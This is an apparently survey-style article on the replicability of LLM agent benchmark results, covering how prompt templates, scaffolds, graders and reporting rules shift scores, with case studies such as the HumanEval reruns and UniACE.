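# Replicability of LLM agent evaluations: prompt templates, failure taxonomies and shared tooling

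## What replicating an agent evaluation means

An agent evaluation tests how well a language model carries out tasks that take many steps and require tools, such as fixing a bug in a code repository or posting to a web forum. The agent is a language model running in a loop, where it calls tools and receives the results until it stops or something stops it. A benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring method so that different teams' scores should be comparable, but often they are not. For example, two teams may publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and a reader of both reports cannot work out why.

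The usual proposal is for teams to release, along with the score, their prompts, the code around the model, the environment, the grading code, the records of each attempt, and the categories they used for failures. What such a release can achieve depends on what produced the score and what counts as checking it.

### From task to score

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 tasks, each based on an issue (a bug report or a request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI, which created the benchmark in 2024, now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), contamination is growing, meaning that the tasks have appeared in models' training data. The way the benchmark is scored is still typical.

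A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The evaluation runner is the software that starts tasks, runs agents on them, calls the grader and stores results. It begins a rollout by opening a container with a copy of the project. That copy is the environment, which in other benchmarks may be a set of websites, a database or a simulated customer. The scaffold, the code around the model that makes it an agent, then inserts the issue into a prompt template (text with placeholders), adds descriptions of the available tools and sends the result to the model. The model might reply with a request to open a file. The scaffold parses the reply, carries out the request in the environment, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits its fix or reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time.

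Then the grader decides whether the rollout succeeded. A grader can be code, another model or a person. Here it is the project's test suite. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and no working test breaks. It also separates the record of a rollout (its trace or trajectory) from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Checking the trace and checking the database can therefore give different results for the same rollout.

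*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, gives the loop a formal definition. A scaffold $h$ consists of three procedures, $C$, $U$ and $T$. For a model $m$ on a task $x$, with $s$ as the current state, one turn of the loop is

$$c = C(s), \quad a \sim m(c), \quad (o, s') \sim U(s, a, x).$$

$C$ builds the context $c$ that the model sees, and the model draws an action $a$ from its distribution of possible replies. $U$ carries out the action, returns the observation $o$ and updates the state, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. The new state $s'$ replaces $s$, and the loop repeats until $T(s)$ signals a stop. The grader then maps the whole trajectory $\tau$ to a score $R_x(\tau)$ between 0 and 1. Both the model's reply and the environment's response involve chance. The agent is the pair $(m, h)$ of model and harness, so the score belongs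 to the pair. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison on SWE-bench Pro in which the same model scored almost ten points apart under two scaffolds.

The last part is the reporting rule, the procedure that turns graded rollouts into a published score. It determines which tasks count, how crashed rollouts are treated, and how many attempts the agent gets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* page for the 484 of 500 tasks that it validated on its own infrastructure. The number of attempts can change the same agent's score far more. An agent that solves each task with probability 0.75 has a pass@1 (the chance that one attempt succeeds) of 75%, a pass@3 (the chance that at least one of three succeeds) of 98%, and a pass^3 (the chance that all three succeed) of 42%.

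Much of the literature uses "harness" for both the scaffold and the evaluation runner. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word from the test harness of software engineering to the evaluation harness of machine learning and then to the agent harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, distinguishes SWE-bench's harness, which wraps an agent to run it against tasks, from an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act. The two overlap in practice. Anthropic's definition of an evaluation harness includes providing instructions and tools, which is also a scaffold's job. A team that says it has released its harness may therefore have released either one, and some of the prompt text may be in the other.

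### Repetition, reproduction and replication

Repetition, reproduction and replication are different checks with similar names. In a repetition, the same team runs the same evaluation again. In a reproduction, another team uses the released materials and gets the same result, allowing for chance variation. In a replication, another team uses its own implementation or setup and reaches a finding consistent with the original.

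These definitions stay close to those of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a scholarly society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as reproduced if an independent group obtains it with the author's artifacts, and as replicated if the group obtains it with artifacts developed completely independently. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) adds repeatability, which means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computations. In 2020 ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" on the advice of NISO, a standards body, so older computing papers may use the two words in the opposite senses.

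*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, distinguishes the two terms differently. It defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies of the same question, "each of which has obtained its own data". Who does the work matters less, and the same investigators in the same laboratory can carry out a replication.

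The two schemes agree for most computational work but diverge for agent evaluations, because it is unclear what counts as the data. If the data are the benchmark's tasks, a second team that reruns a released agent is using the same data and attempting a reproduction. If the data are the rollouts, the team is collecting new data, which makes the work a replication under the National Academies' definition, even if the code is unchanged. A reproduction in the strict sense would then mean recomputing the score from stored traces.

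| What happens | Term | ACM | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same team runs its agent again | Repetition | Repeatability | Replication, if rollouts are data |
| Another team recomputes the score from stored traces | Reproduction | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
| Another team runs the released agent afresh | Reproduction | Reproducibility | Replication, if rollouts are data |
| Another team builds its own scaffold | Replication | Replicability | Replicability |

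The National Academies and ACM also differ on how closely results must agree. The National Academies expect near-bitwise agreement in many reproductions, while ACM asks for agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment. Only the looser standard suits fresh rollouts, because a model's replies vary from run to run. This is why the definition of reproduction includes the words "within chance".

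Suppose a laboratory reports that its agent solves 70% of SWE-bench Verified. If the laboratory runs the agent on the 500 tasks again, that is a repetition. If a university group downloads the scaffold, prompts, container images and grader and also gets about 70%, it has reproduced the result. If a third team writes its own scaffold around the same model, it is attempting a replication, and whether it succeeds depends on which finding it is testing. A claim that one model outperforms another may hold under the new scaffold even if the 70% figure does not.

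Some comparisons fit none of the three terms. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its SWE-bench Verified scaffold in February 2026. Its scores from before and after the upgrade come from the same team but different setups, so a difference between them is not evidence that repetition has failed.

### A gap of ten points

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) explain in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that their audit began when a paper and a blog post reported SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model from the same provider. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository and still could not decide which score to cite. One team had used the official agent loop and the other a custom one. The official loop's version tag had since changed, so it was hard to recover which version the first team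 had used.

If both teams ran the whole benchmark, chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap between their scores. With one rollout per task and independent outcomes, the standard deviation of a score over 500 tasks is at most $\sqrt{0.25/500}$, or 2.2 percentage points, and that of the difference between two such scores is at most 3.2 points. Readers first need to know how many tasks were run, because on a random subset of 100 the limit for a single score rises to 5 points and a ten-point gap is much less surprising.

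When two teams report different scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, whether the second report is a failed replication of the first depends on what the reports claimed. If the claim was that the model scores a certain percentage on the benchmark, the replication failed. If the claim was about the model inside a particular scaffold, the two reports measured different agents and do not contradict each other. A report that gives only a model name and a percentage can be read either way. The disagreement doesn't show whether either team can repeat its own result, and it isn't a failed reproduction, because neither team ran the other's materials.

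To settle the matter, someone would have to rerun the official loop exactly as the first team ran it. If the old score came back, reproduction would have succeeded, and the search could move on to the differences between the two setups, starting with the scaffold. If it did not come back, the first report would be in doubt whatever the second one said. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template for disclosure amounts to a list of what that rerun requires:

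- the benchmark's version, the task list and the grader's version;
- the scaffold's exact code version, system prompt, tools and stopping rule;
- a container digest, which is a hash that identifies the exact content of a software image (a tag can move to another image);
- the model's name, the sampling settings, the number of attempts per task and the date of the run.

The date matters because providers can point an existing model name at a new model without announcing it. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, nobody can rerun the evaluation on it.

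### The 2024 reruns

Researchers worried about reproducibility in machine learning long before agents. An early and influential demonstration of the problem in agent evaluations was *AI Agents That Matter*, published in July 2024. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) at Princeton University reran three agents with public code, LATS, LDB and Reflexion, and compared the results with the published scores. Each agent writes a program, tests it against examples and tries again if it fails. The researchers ran several versions of them, five times each, on all 164 short programming problems in HumanEval.

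| System on HumanEval | Published score (%) | Mean of five reruns (%) | Range of reruns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4 | 88.0 | 82.3–91.5 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 78.7–83.5 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 89.6 | 91.0 | 89.0–92.1 |
| LDB, debugging Reflexion's programs with GPT-3.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 86.6–91.5 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 82.9 | 80.2 | 78.7–82.9 |
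| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 86.0–90.9 |
| GPT-4 alone, as LDB's baseline | 75.0 | 89.6 | 87.8–90.9 |

Four of the six published agent scores are higher than the best of five reruns. The largest discrepancy is in the baseline for the LDB agent, plain GPT-4, which scored 75.0% in the LDB paper and averaged 89.6% in the reruns. The apparent gain from adding GPT-3.5 as a debugger to GPT-4 falls from 14.6 points in the published figures to 1.4 in the reruns.

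Part of the baseline's rise may come from the change of model. The reruns used an April 2024 version of GPT-4. When Kapoor and colleagues tried the June 2023 version, the baseline averaged 86.5%, still more than eleven points above the published score. Because the model and task list changed, these reruns were not pure reproductions in the sense defined above, although they used the original authors' code.

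Kapoor and colleagues found specific causes for some of the other gaps. The LATS team had dropped four problems and had checked some solutions against only a subset of the tests, which let wrong programs pass. The incomplete testing accounted for about 3 of the 6.4 points LATS lost with GPT-4. The paper also omitted some settings, which Kapoor and colleagues got by writing to the LATS team. The Reflexion team had dropped the three problems that lack example tests and had not reported it. Even if the agent would have failed all three, that would explain only 1.7 of the 3.2 points Reflexion lost. The LDB paper credited GPT-3.5 with some programs that GPT-4 had written.

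Kapoor and colleagues report faults in WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, rather than new scores. The copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so posting tasks that run one after another are more likely to fail. The limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks for STeP, then the top agent on the leaderboard. In one log, STeP correctly concludes that the limit has blocked its post and gives up, but the evaluation marks the task as solved. STeP's team had also left out eight tasks.

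Kapoor and colleagues mostly do not blame the agents' developers. HumanEval's makers designed it for models that answer once, so teams whose agents needed example tests each had to adapt it in their own way. Cost discouraged the repeated runs that would have shown how much results varied. One team allowed its agent $4 per task, and at that limit a single run through the more than 2,000 tasks in the full SWE-bench could cost over $8,000. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a standard framework for evaluating agents and released their own code.

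### The argument for releasing materials

The case for releasing an evaluation's materials rests on three premises.

1. The released materials fix everything that moves the score beyond chance. Whatever in the prompts, scaffold, environment, grader or reporting rule can shift the result is in the release, and the model is still available in the same version. A second team that runs the release will then get the same score, give or take the variation between runs.
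2. Two teams will interpret results and failures alike. Given the same rollouts, they will agree on which succeeded, and they will assign the failures to the same categories of a failure taxonomy, a defined set of reasons why rollouts fail with rules for applying them.
3. Another team can run the materials, and will. It has the computing power, the money, the access to the model and the skill, and it has enough reason to spend them on somebody else's result.

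Therefore the result can be checked elsewhere.

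## Prompt templates

In an agent evaluation, the model gets all its information about the task from the text the scaffold sends. A release meant to make the score reproducible must therefore specify all of that text, which includes more than the word "prompt" suggests.

### What the model reads

A rollout usually begins with a system prompt, which gives the model its role and rules, and a task instruction. Tool descriptions accompany them, giving each tool's name, arguments and purpose. Some scaffolds add demonstrations, which are examples of solved tasks. The model later receives tool outputs and the scaffold's messages about failed calls or replies that the parser cannot read.

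Models other than the agent also have prompts. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a language model plays the customer, and its prompt shapes what it tells the agent and when it ends the conversation. If a model grades the rollouts, its prompt sets the standard for success, though two grading models may apply the same prompt differently.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, published the full set of templates for an early coding agent. They reach the model in this order:

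1. The system template describes the command line, documents each command and asks for replies with one passage of discussion and one command.
2. The demonstration template shows a solved task from the benchmark's development set.
3. The instance template gives the issue to fix, instructions and a list of tips.
4. After each command, the next-step template shows the output, the open file and the current directory. If a command prints nothing, a fixed sentence tells the model that it ran successfully.
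5. The collapsed-observation template replaces all but the last five outputs with a line stating how many lines the scaffold has removed.
6. The error template answers a malformed reply and repeats the required format. Three malformed replies in a row end the rollout.

A prompt template can take a lot of work to write. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent on development tasks, read its failures and added tips to the template to prevent them. One tip is to jump straight to a line number instead of scrolling. A team that rebuilt SWE-agent from a description of its tools would have the same commands but not these tips.

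*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) prints some text that is easy to overlook: its exact tool descriptions, the stub that replaces deleted tool output, and the reminders an agent gets when it repeats a call with the same arguments. The reminder depends on whether the call keeps failing in the same way.

The same text can also reach the model in different ways. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, describes two scaffolds for τ-bench's airline tasks. One puts the airline's policy in the system prompt, while the other leaves it in a file that the agent has to open. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, includes instructions such as "don't guess the answer" in the tasks themselves. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which describes the public leaderboard HAL, such instructions belong in the scaffold. Some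 models followed them so literally that they refused to answer even when they had enough information.

With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the chat template can also vary between evaluations. This template turns the messages into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers between the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results. It comes with the model, but the developer may revise it, so two teams can have the same weights and different chat templates. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from vLLM, which makes a program for running open models, advises Kimi K2 users to take a copy whose chat template is newer than a named commit, for compatibility in tool calling. Kimi K3 has no text template. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that a Python program builds the token sequence directly, and that vLLM has written its own versions of it in Python and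 Rust. To make an evaluation of K3 replicable, a team would therefore release the code it used instead of a template.

### Templates and rendered prompts

The rendered prompt is what the model receives after code has filled in a template's placeholders. Suppose that two teams use this template after every command:

```
Output of your last command:
{output}
Steps left: {steps_left}
```

The agent has just run a test suite, which printed four lines:

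```
test_login passed
test_logout passed
test_reset FAILED: KeyError 'email'
1 failed, 2 passed
```

Both teams cut tool output to two lines, and neither has set a limit on steps. Team A's code keeps the first two lines and fills the missing limit with Python's word for an absent value:

```
Output of your last command:
test_login passed
test_logout passed
Steps left: None
```

Team B's code keeps the last two lines and has a default for the missing limit:

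```
Output of your last command:
test_reset FAILED: KeyError 'email'
1 failed, 2 passed
Steps left: unlimited
```

Two teams can publish identical prompt templates even though their models receive different information once the templates are filled in. For example, one team's model might get a prompt suggesting that the tests pass and that it must submit now, while the other's gets a prompt showing that a bug remains and that there is time to fix it.

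Real frameworks differ in similar ways. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) tested how four frameworks, from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and LangChain, handle results in the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for connecting agents to tools. Patodiya passed 18 fixed results through pinned versions of the frameworks and inspected the output before any model was involved. Patodiya found 13 distinct divergences, involving structured values, error flags, and rich content such as images and links. Google's framework met all the main requirements. The requirements were strict, though, and most of the OpenAI framework's failures on rich content disappear if a missing optional field counts as an empty one. Patodiya did not measure whether any of the divergences would alter a model's behaviour.

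A release that lets another team rebuild what the model read needs four things:

- the verbatim text of every template, including tool descriptions, error messages and the prompts of the simulated user and the judge;
- the code that fills the templates, with its truncation limits and defaults, and the chat template if the model is open-weight;
- one complete rendered conversation, preferably one with an error message and some truncated output in it;
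- a version number or hash that covers both the text and the code.

A second team can test its own copy of the code without paying for model calls by feeding the recorded replies and tool outputs through it and comparing the result with the published rendered conversation, character by character. With a closed model, the team can compare the text only up to the request sent to the provider, which does the rest of the formatting on its own servers.

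Some teams already publish their prompts. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for penetration testing, prints its complete templates with the variables in braces. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026), a benchmark of tool descriptions, goes further by releasing the agent's and the judge's prompts inside the source code that uses them.

### How far the text moves the score

An early warning about replicability came from MMLU, a non-agent benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower there than in the paper that introduced them. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face traced the discrepancy by running several models through three codebases: the one by MMLU's creators, Stanford's HELM, and the EleutherAI harness that the leaderboard used.

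| Model | Original code (%) | HELM (%) | EleutherAI harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B scored 14.9 points lower on MMLU in the EleutherAI harness than in HELM, which put it behind Falcon-40B. The prompts were almost alike, except that EleutherAI's omitted an opening line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:" before the options. The scoring methods differed more. The original MMLU code compared the probabilities the model gave the letters A, B, C and D. HELM checked whether the most probable next token was the correct letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of the letter and the full text of the option.

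Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the scoring separately, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap. They only partly support the common explanation that prompt wording caused it. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their code to match the original.

Experiments on agents have varied the text alone. SPRING-5 has 344 tasks in 20 families, each built around one tool. For each tool, Huang wrote an honest description and a degraded one that omits a single rule, chosen so that a competent engineer would not guess it. The score, called a cost index, is the number of tool calls counted against the agent divided by the number a correct solver needs. A wrong answer counts as the full budget of 25 calls, so the index mostly reflects how many tasks the agent gets right. The smaller of two GPT-5.6 models had an index of 13.35 in one run with the degraded descriptions and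 1.20 with the honest ones, close to the ideal of 1.

That difference is far larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. When Huang evaluated identical text twice, the ratio between the two results fell between 0.64 and 1.56 in 95% of comparisons. The traces for 54% of the wrong answers contained no error, refusal or retry, so a team without the missing sentence would have little sign that anything was wrong.

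Huang planted these defects, so real descriptions may be less fragile. But one test used the existing description of the order-lookup tool in τ-bench's retail tasks, which includes a warning that order numbers begin with "#". When Huang deleted that sentence and its example, the cost rose from the ideal to 17.4 times the ideal. Error messages also affect cost. Two of the SPRING-5 tools are identical except that one includes a hint about how to proceed when it rejects a call. The smaller model's cost index was 11.6 with that hint and 25.0 without it.

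Even an accurate change to a tool description can lead an agent to call the wrong tool. One automatic rewrite added a correct statement about access rights to the description of a search tool. The agent then sent some calls to a neighbouring tool whose purpose sounded similar (10 of 416 in one run). Huang saw no such calls in 2,064 sessions with the original and hand-written descriptions. Tool descriptions affect one another, so a team should release all the descriptions given to the model, including those of tools it never needed.

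Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOCSCHISEL*, identified 17 kinds of information that ordinary tool descriptions contain, such as usage examples and parameter types. They added or removed one kind at a time in WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks. A single change moved the success rate by 6.34 percentage points on average. For 12 of the 17 kinds, the direction of the effect differed between GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

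That last count is weaker evidence than it looks. If a coin flip decided the direction of each effect, three models would disagree three times in four, or on about 13 of the 17 fields. The size of individual effects is more informative. Removing the label that marks a parameter as optional lowered success for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Models do not always follow the instructions in their prompts. In *CodeCompass* (2026), the system prompt required coding agents to call a particular tool before editing any file, but they never called it in 51 of 88 trials. They used the tool more after the researchers added a mandatory checklist at the end of the prompt. Describing the prompt as "instructs the agent to use the tool" would not distinguish the two versions.

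Other experiments found little sensitivity to the prompt. *PentestEval* includes one paraphrase of each of its templates. The largest change was a drop of 0.16 in GPT-3.5-Turbo's recall on one stage. No measure changed by more than 0.07 for GPT-4o or Qwen-Max, and the main conclusions held. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on a language model, varies the wording, level of detail, position of the problem and answer format on question-answering and mathematics tests. The standard deviation between prompts ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 points across three models.

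These results are consistent if the information in the text matters most. A paraphrase keeps every fact the model needs, and recent models mostly cope with it. The degraded SPRING-5 descriptions omit a fact, which the agent can then learn only by trial and error. Better models may need less help, since the larger GPT-5.6 model solved four of the 20 families from the degraded text. But a team that reconstructs a prompt from a paper's summary is likely to lose facts as well as phrasing, and the experiments that found small effects did not test that case.

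### Test tasks among the demonstrations

Demonstrations usually have a modest effect. Without one, SWE-agent solved 49 instead of 54 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and a simpler agent with only a command line solved 22 instead of 33. Chance could account for either difference. A demonstration taken from the test itself can distort results far more.

HAL's team ran several models on τ-bench's airline tasks with the few-shot agent from the benchmark's official repository. This agent loads a handful of solved examples from a file and includes them in the prompt. After about $1,000 of runs, the team examined the logs with Docent, which uses a language model to search through traces, and found that the file contained examples from the test set. The team excluded every result from that agent because the prompts had included solutions to tasks on which the models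 were scored.

The overlap between the demonstrations and the test tasks could be discovered only because the file was public. If τ-bench's developers had released only scores and the words "few-shot agent", no outsider could have compared the two. HAL's team had the file from the start but noticed the overlap only after paying for the runs. Searching the rendered prompts for each test task beforehand would have taken almost no effort.

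### One template for all models, or one for each

A released template lets researchers run every model with identical text. This may still be unfair to some models, because developers write prompts while watching how particular models respond.

SWE-agent shows how an interface designed around one model could favour that model. Yang and colleagues designed its interface around GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench, against 10.46% for Claude 3 Opus. In a simpler setup, where the model received some relevant files and wrote a fix in one step, Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% and GPT-4 Turbo 1.31%. This reversal doesn't prove favouritism, because the two setups also demand different skills. But Yang and colleagues did find that models differ in whether a demonstration works better as one labelled message or as a series of past turns. *The Double Measurement Confound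 in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) also reports that switching between τ-bench's own four scaffolds shifts the same model's reward by up to 0.267 and changes the ranking of models.

Evaluators have answered the objection by keeping one template, tuning one for each model, or averaging results over several. An invented example shows why the choice matters. Each figure is the percentage of tasks solved.

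| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 52 | 54 | 53 | 53 |

When both models use template 1, model A wins by 8 points, but it loses by 4 when both use template 2. If each model gets its best template, A wins 60 to 54. On average across templates, model B wins by 3 points.

Using one template for all models measures how well each model performs with that particular text, which may have been written for a different model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) takes this approach because developers had been reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting. CRFM ran all models with simple, standardized prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction. The method is inexpensive and easy to reproduce, but the ranking may depend on a choice of template that nobody has tested.

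A score obtained with tuned prompts depends on how much tuning was done, so it means little unless the tuning budget is reported. Lu and colleagues report theirs in usable detail. Their system runs the agent, has a language model diagnose the failures, and revises each tool's description up to five times, which takes 12.65 minutes per tool on average. They computed the final score on 829 queries that were not used in tuning. Averaged over the settings they tested, the success rate showed a relative increase of 96% over the original descriptions.

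The tuning budget includes more than time and the number of revisions. Lu and colleagues also changed the model that rewrote the tool descriptions while keeping the agent on GPT-4o. The agent solved 21.25% of the data-analysis tasks when GPT-4o did the rewriting and 56.25% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. In SPRING-5, a method given only the tool's formal schema closed 1% of the gap between the degraded and ideal descriptions. One given every training transcript closed 33%, and one also given information on which answers were correct closed 58%. A fair comparison of tuned models would have to hold time, revisions, the rewriting model and the information available for rewriting equal.

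Prompt templates may not always need separate tuning for each model. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) presents a trained rewriter whose improvements carried over to new domains without retraining. It raised the success rate by 61% when agents had more than 150 tools to choose from. If some descriptions are better regardless of the model, a shared template can be improved without favouring any one model, although success in new domains doesn't show that every model benefits.

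Testing several templates measures typical performance and how much it varies. *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses eight random seeds for each prompt so that differences between prompts do not merely reflect sampling. The result still depends on which prompts are included. Cost is a greater obstacle for agents. Five templates with eight seeds each would require forty runs of the benchmark, and HAL's team could afford only one run for most of its evaluations.

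Many teams comparing models can probably afford at most one shared template and a second as a check. If the ranking changes with the second template, the difference between the models is not robust to the prompt. Tuned scores suit claims about the best a model can do, but another team can reproduce them only if the final text for each model is released. To attempt a replication, that team also needs the tuning procedure, because new tuning will produce different text.

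## The scaffold around the model

Two teams can send a model the same prompts and still get different results, because the scaffold also controls what happens between messages.

### How a scaffold turns success into failure

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use, includes questions that take several web searches to answer. One asks for the current headmistress of the school attended by the head coach of the team with the most Olympic titles in women's football. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this question to Gemini 2.5 Flash in two scaffolds, BFCL's own and their general-purpose one, UniACE, with the same search tools. Both runs opened with the same three searches, which identified the coach, Emma Hayes, but not the school. In BFCL's scaffold, the model then answered "I do not know", ending the rollout after 3 of its 20 permitted steps.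 In UniACE, the model kept searching and found the headmistress in five steps, or in eight when the search results came without text snippets.

BFCL's prompt suggests "I do not know" as a possible answer, and its code treats any reply without a tool call as final. UniACE accepts an answer only through a dedicated tool, so the same reply could have led to another turn. UniACE's prompt includes a worked example with two searches. The scaffolds also differ in their memory and error messages, so the comparison doesn't show which difference changed the outcome.

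Other parts of the loop, such as how the scaffold builds the context, can matter as much. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* compares scaffolds on coding tasks, the simplest of which appends every earlier step to the prompt. Models in that scaffold often found a plausible fix but lost track of relevant information, ran out of steps or broke tests that had been passing. A scaffold that summarised old steps and retrieved the relevant ones led to smaller patches that broke fewer tests, although it also had simpler tool descriptions and clearer error messages.

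The tools an agent is given can raise or lower its score. The same paper cites a case in which Vercel, a web-hosting company, cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. In another case, adding a search tool raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by about two points, enough to reverse the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The scaffold must then parse the model's reply into an action. AgentBench, a suite of tasks that includes database queries and web shopping, originally had models write their actions as text in a fixed format. When Zhu and colleagues switched to structured tool calls, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on the database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. Judging from the traces, most of the gain seems to have come from fewer replies that the scaffold couldn't parse.

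If an action fails, the scaffold may retry it, show the model the error or do neither. It may also check the model's work. In the coding experiment, models without such checks sometimes took a failed command or an empty test run as evidence that a fix had worked. The simplest scaffold also accepted empty patches, which the others rejected.

Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme case from their benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service and removes the duplicates. The original scaffold itself retries failed requests, fetches every page and removes duplicates. In a test with five random seeds, seven models from Llama-3.3-70B to Claude Fable 5 submitted byte-identical data every time. When the scaffold left these jobs to the models, four models still scored a perfect 1.0, but GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the other two scored 0.

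In a long rollout, the history may outgrow the model's context window, so the scaffold has to compress it. Terminus-2, the baseline scaffold for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, writes a summary when fewer than 8,000 tokens remain free. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, saw rollouts in which the summary came too late to leave room for another turn. They raised the threshold to 131,072 tokens for two open-weight models. A team that ran the same code with the default threshold could lose rollouts that would have finished with the higher one.

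### Seven benchmarks in one scaffold

Most agent benchmarks come with their own scaffold, so a model's scores on two benchmarks usually reflect two scaffolds as well. Zhu and colleagues built UniACE to run them all in one. It divides a benchmark into three parts:

- the instructions, which include each task's text, the expected answer and sometimes a reference sequence of tool calls;
- the tools, written as Python functions with typed arguments and a description;
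- the environment, meaning the files, databases and services, which UniACE isolates for each task.

The shared scaffold supplies the system prompt, tool-call format, error handling and a limit of 20 steps. UniACE keeps each benchmark's own criteria for success and uses Gemini 3 Flash where those criteria require a model as judge. Zhu and colleagues moved seven benchmarks into this format: AgentBench, BFCL, τ-bench, its successor τ²-bench, BrowseComp, MultiAgentBench and Agent-SafetyBench. They ran 15 models in more than 400,000 rollouts. For every benchmark they included two models with published scores, which allows a direct comparison. Some of the largest changes in score are below.

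| Benchmark and domain | Model | Published score (%) | UniACE score (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 | −32.5 |
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 | +35.7 |
| τ-bench Airline | GPT-4o | 35.2 | 44.0 | +8.8 |
| τ-bench Airline | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.8 | 38.0 | +27.2 |
| τ²-bench Airline | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8 | 40.0 | −23.8 |
| τ²-bench Retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 | −35.5 |
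| τ²-bench Telecom | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2 | 85.1 | −11.1 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9 | 69.3 | +20.4 |
| AgentBench Web Shopping | Llama-2-70B | 5.6 | 54.9 | +49.3 |
| MultiAgentBench Bargaining | Llama-3.1-70B | 72.1 | 38.4 | −33.7 |

The full comparison of task scores covers 23 domains with two models in each. Of the 46 scores, 24 rose and 22 fell, with a median change of about 16 points. The order of the models was more stable, and in 17 of the 23 domains the model with the higher published score also scored higher in UniACE. In four of the six reversals, the models were within three points of each other either before or after the move to UniACE. The reversal in τ-bench Retail was much larger, with GPT-4o going from 41 points ahead to 27 points behind.

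Safety scores also fell on Agent-SafetyBench, where the share of interactions that the scorer judged safe dropped from 37.3% to 22.9% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 31.2% to 21.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Zhu and colleagues suggest that UniACE's tool interface let more actions go through, including unsafe ones that a parsing failure would have stopped in the original scaffold.

### A weak model or a poor port

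Zhu and colleagues attribute the Retail reversal to differences in the two models' replies. In the traces they read, GPT-3.5-Turbo more often produced short tool calls that UniACE could run directly, while GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its calls or broke the format. If that is right, GPT-4o's published score depended partly on a scaffold that could process such replies.

A fault in the port is at least as plausible. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, also beat Gemini 3 Flash (24.4%), Qwen3-235B (31.3%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (41.7%) on the Retail tasks. Of the four recent models in the study, only GPT-5-mini did better, with 59.1%. But on the Airline tasks in the same scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 38.0%. If the newer models were generally bad at producing calls for UniACE, they should have struggled on the Airline tasks as well.

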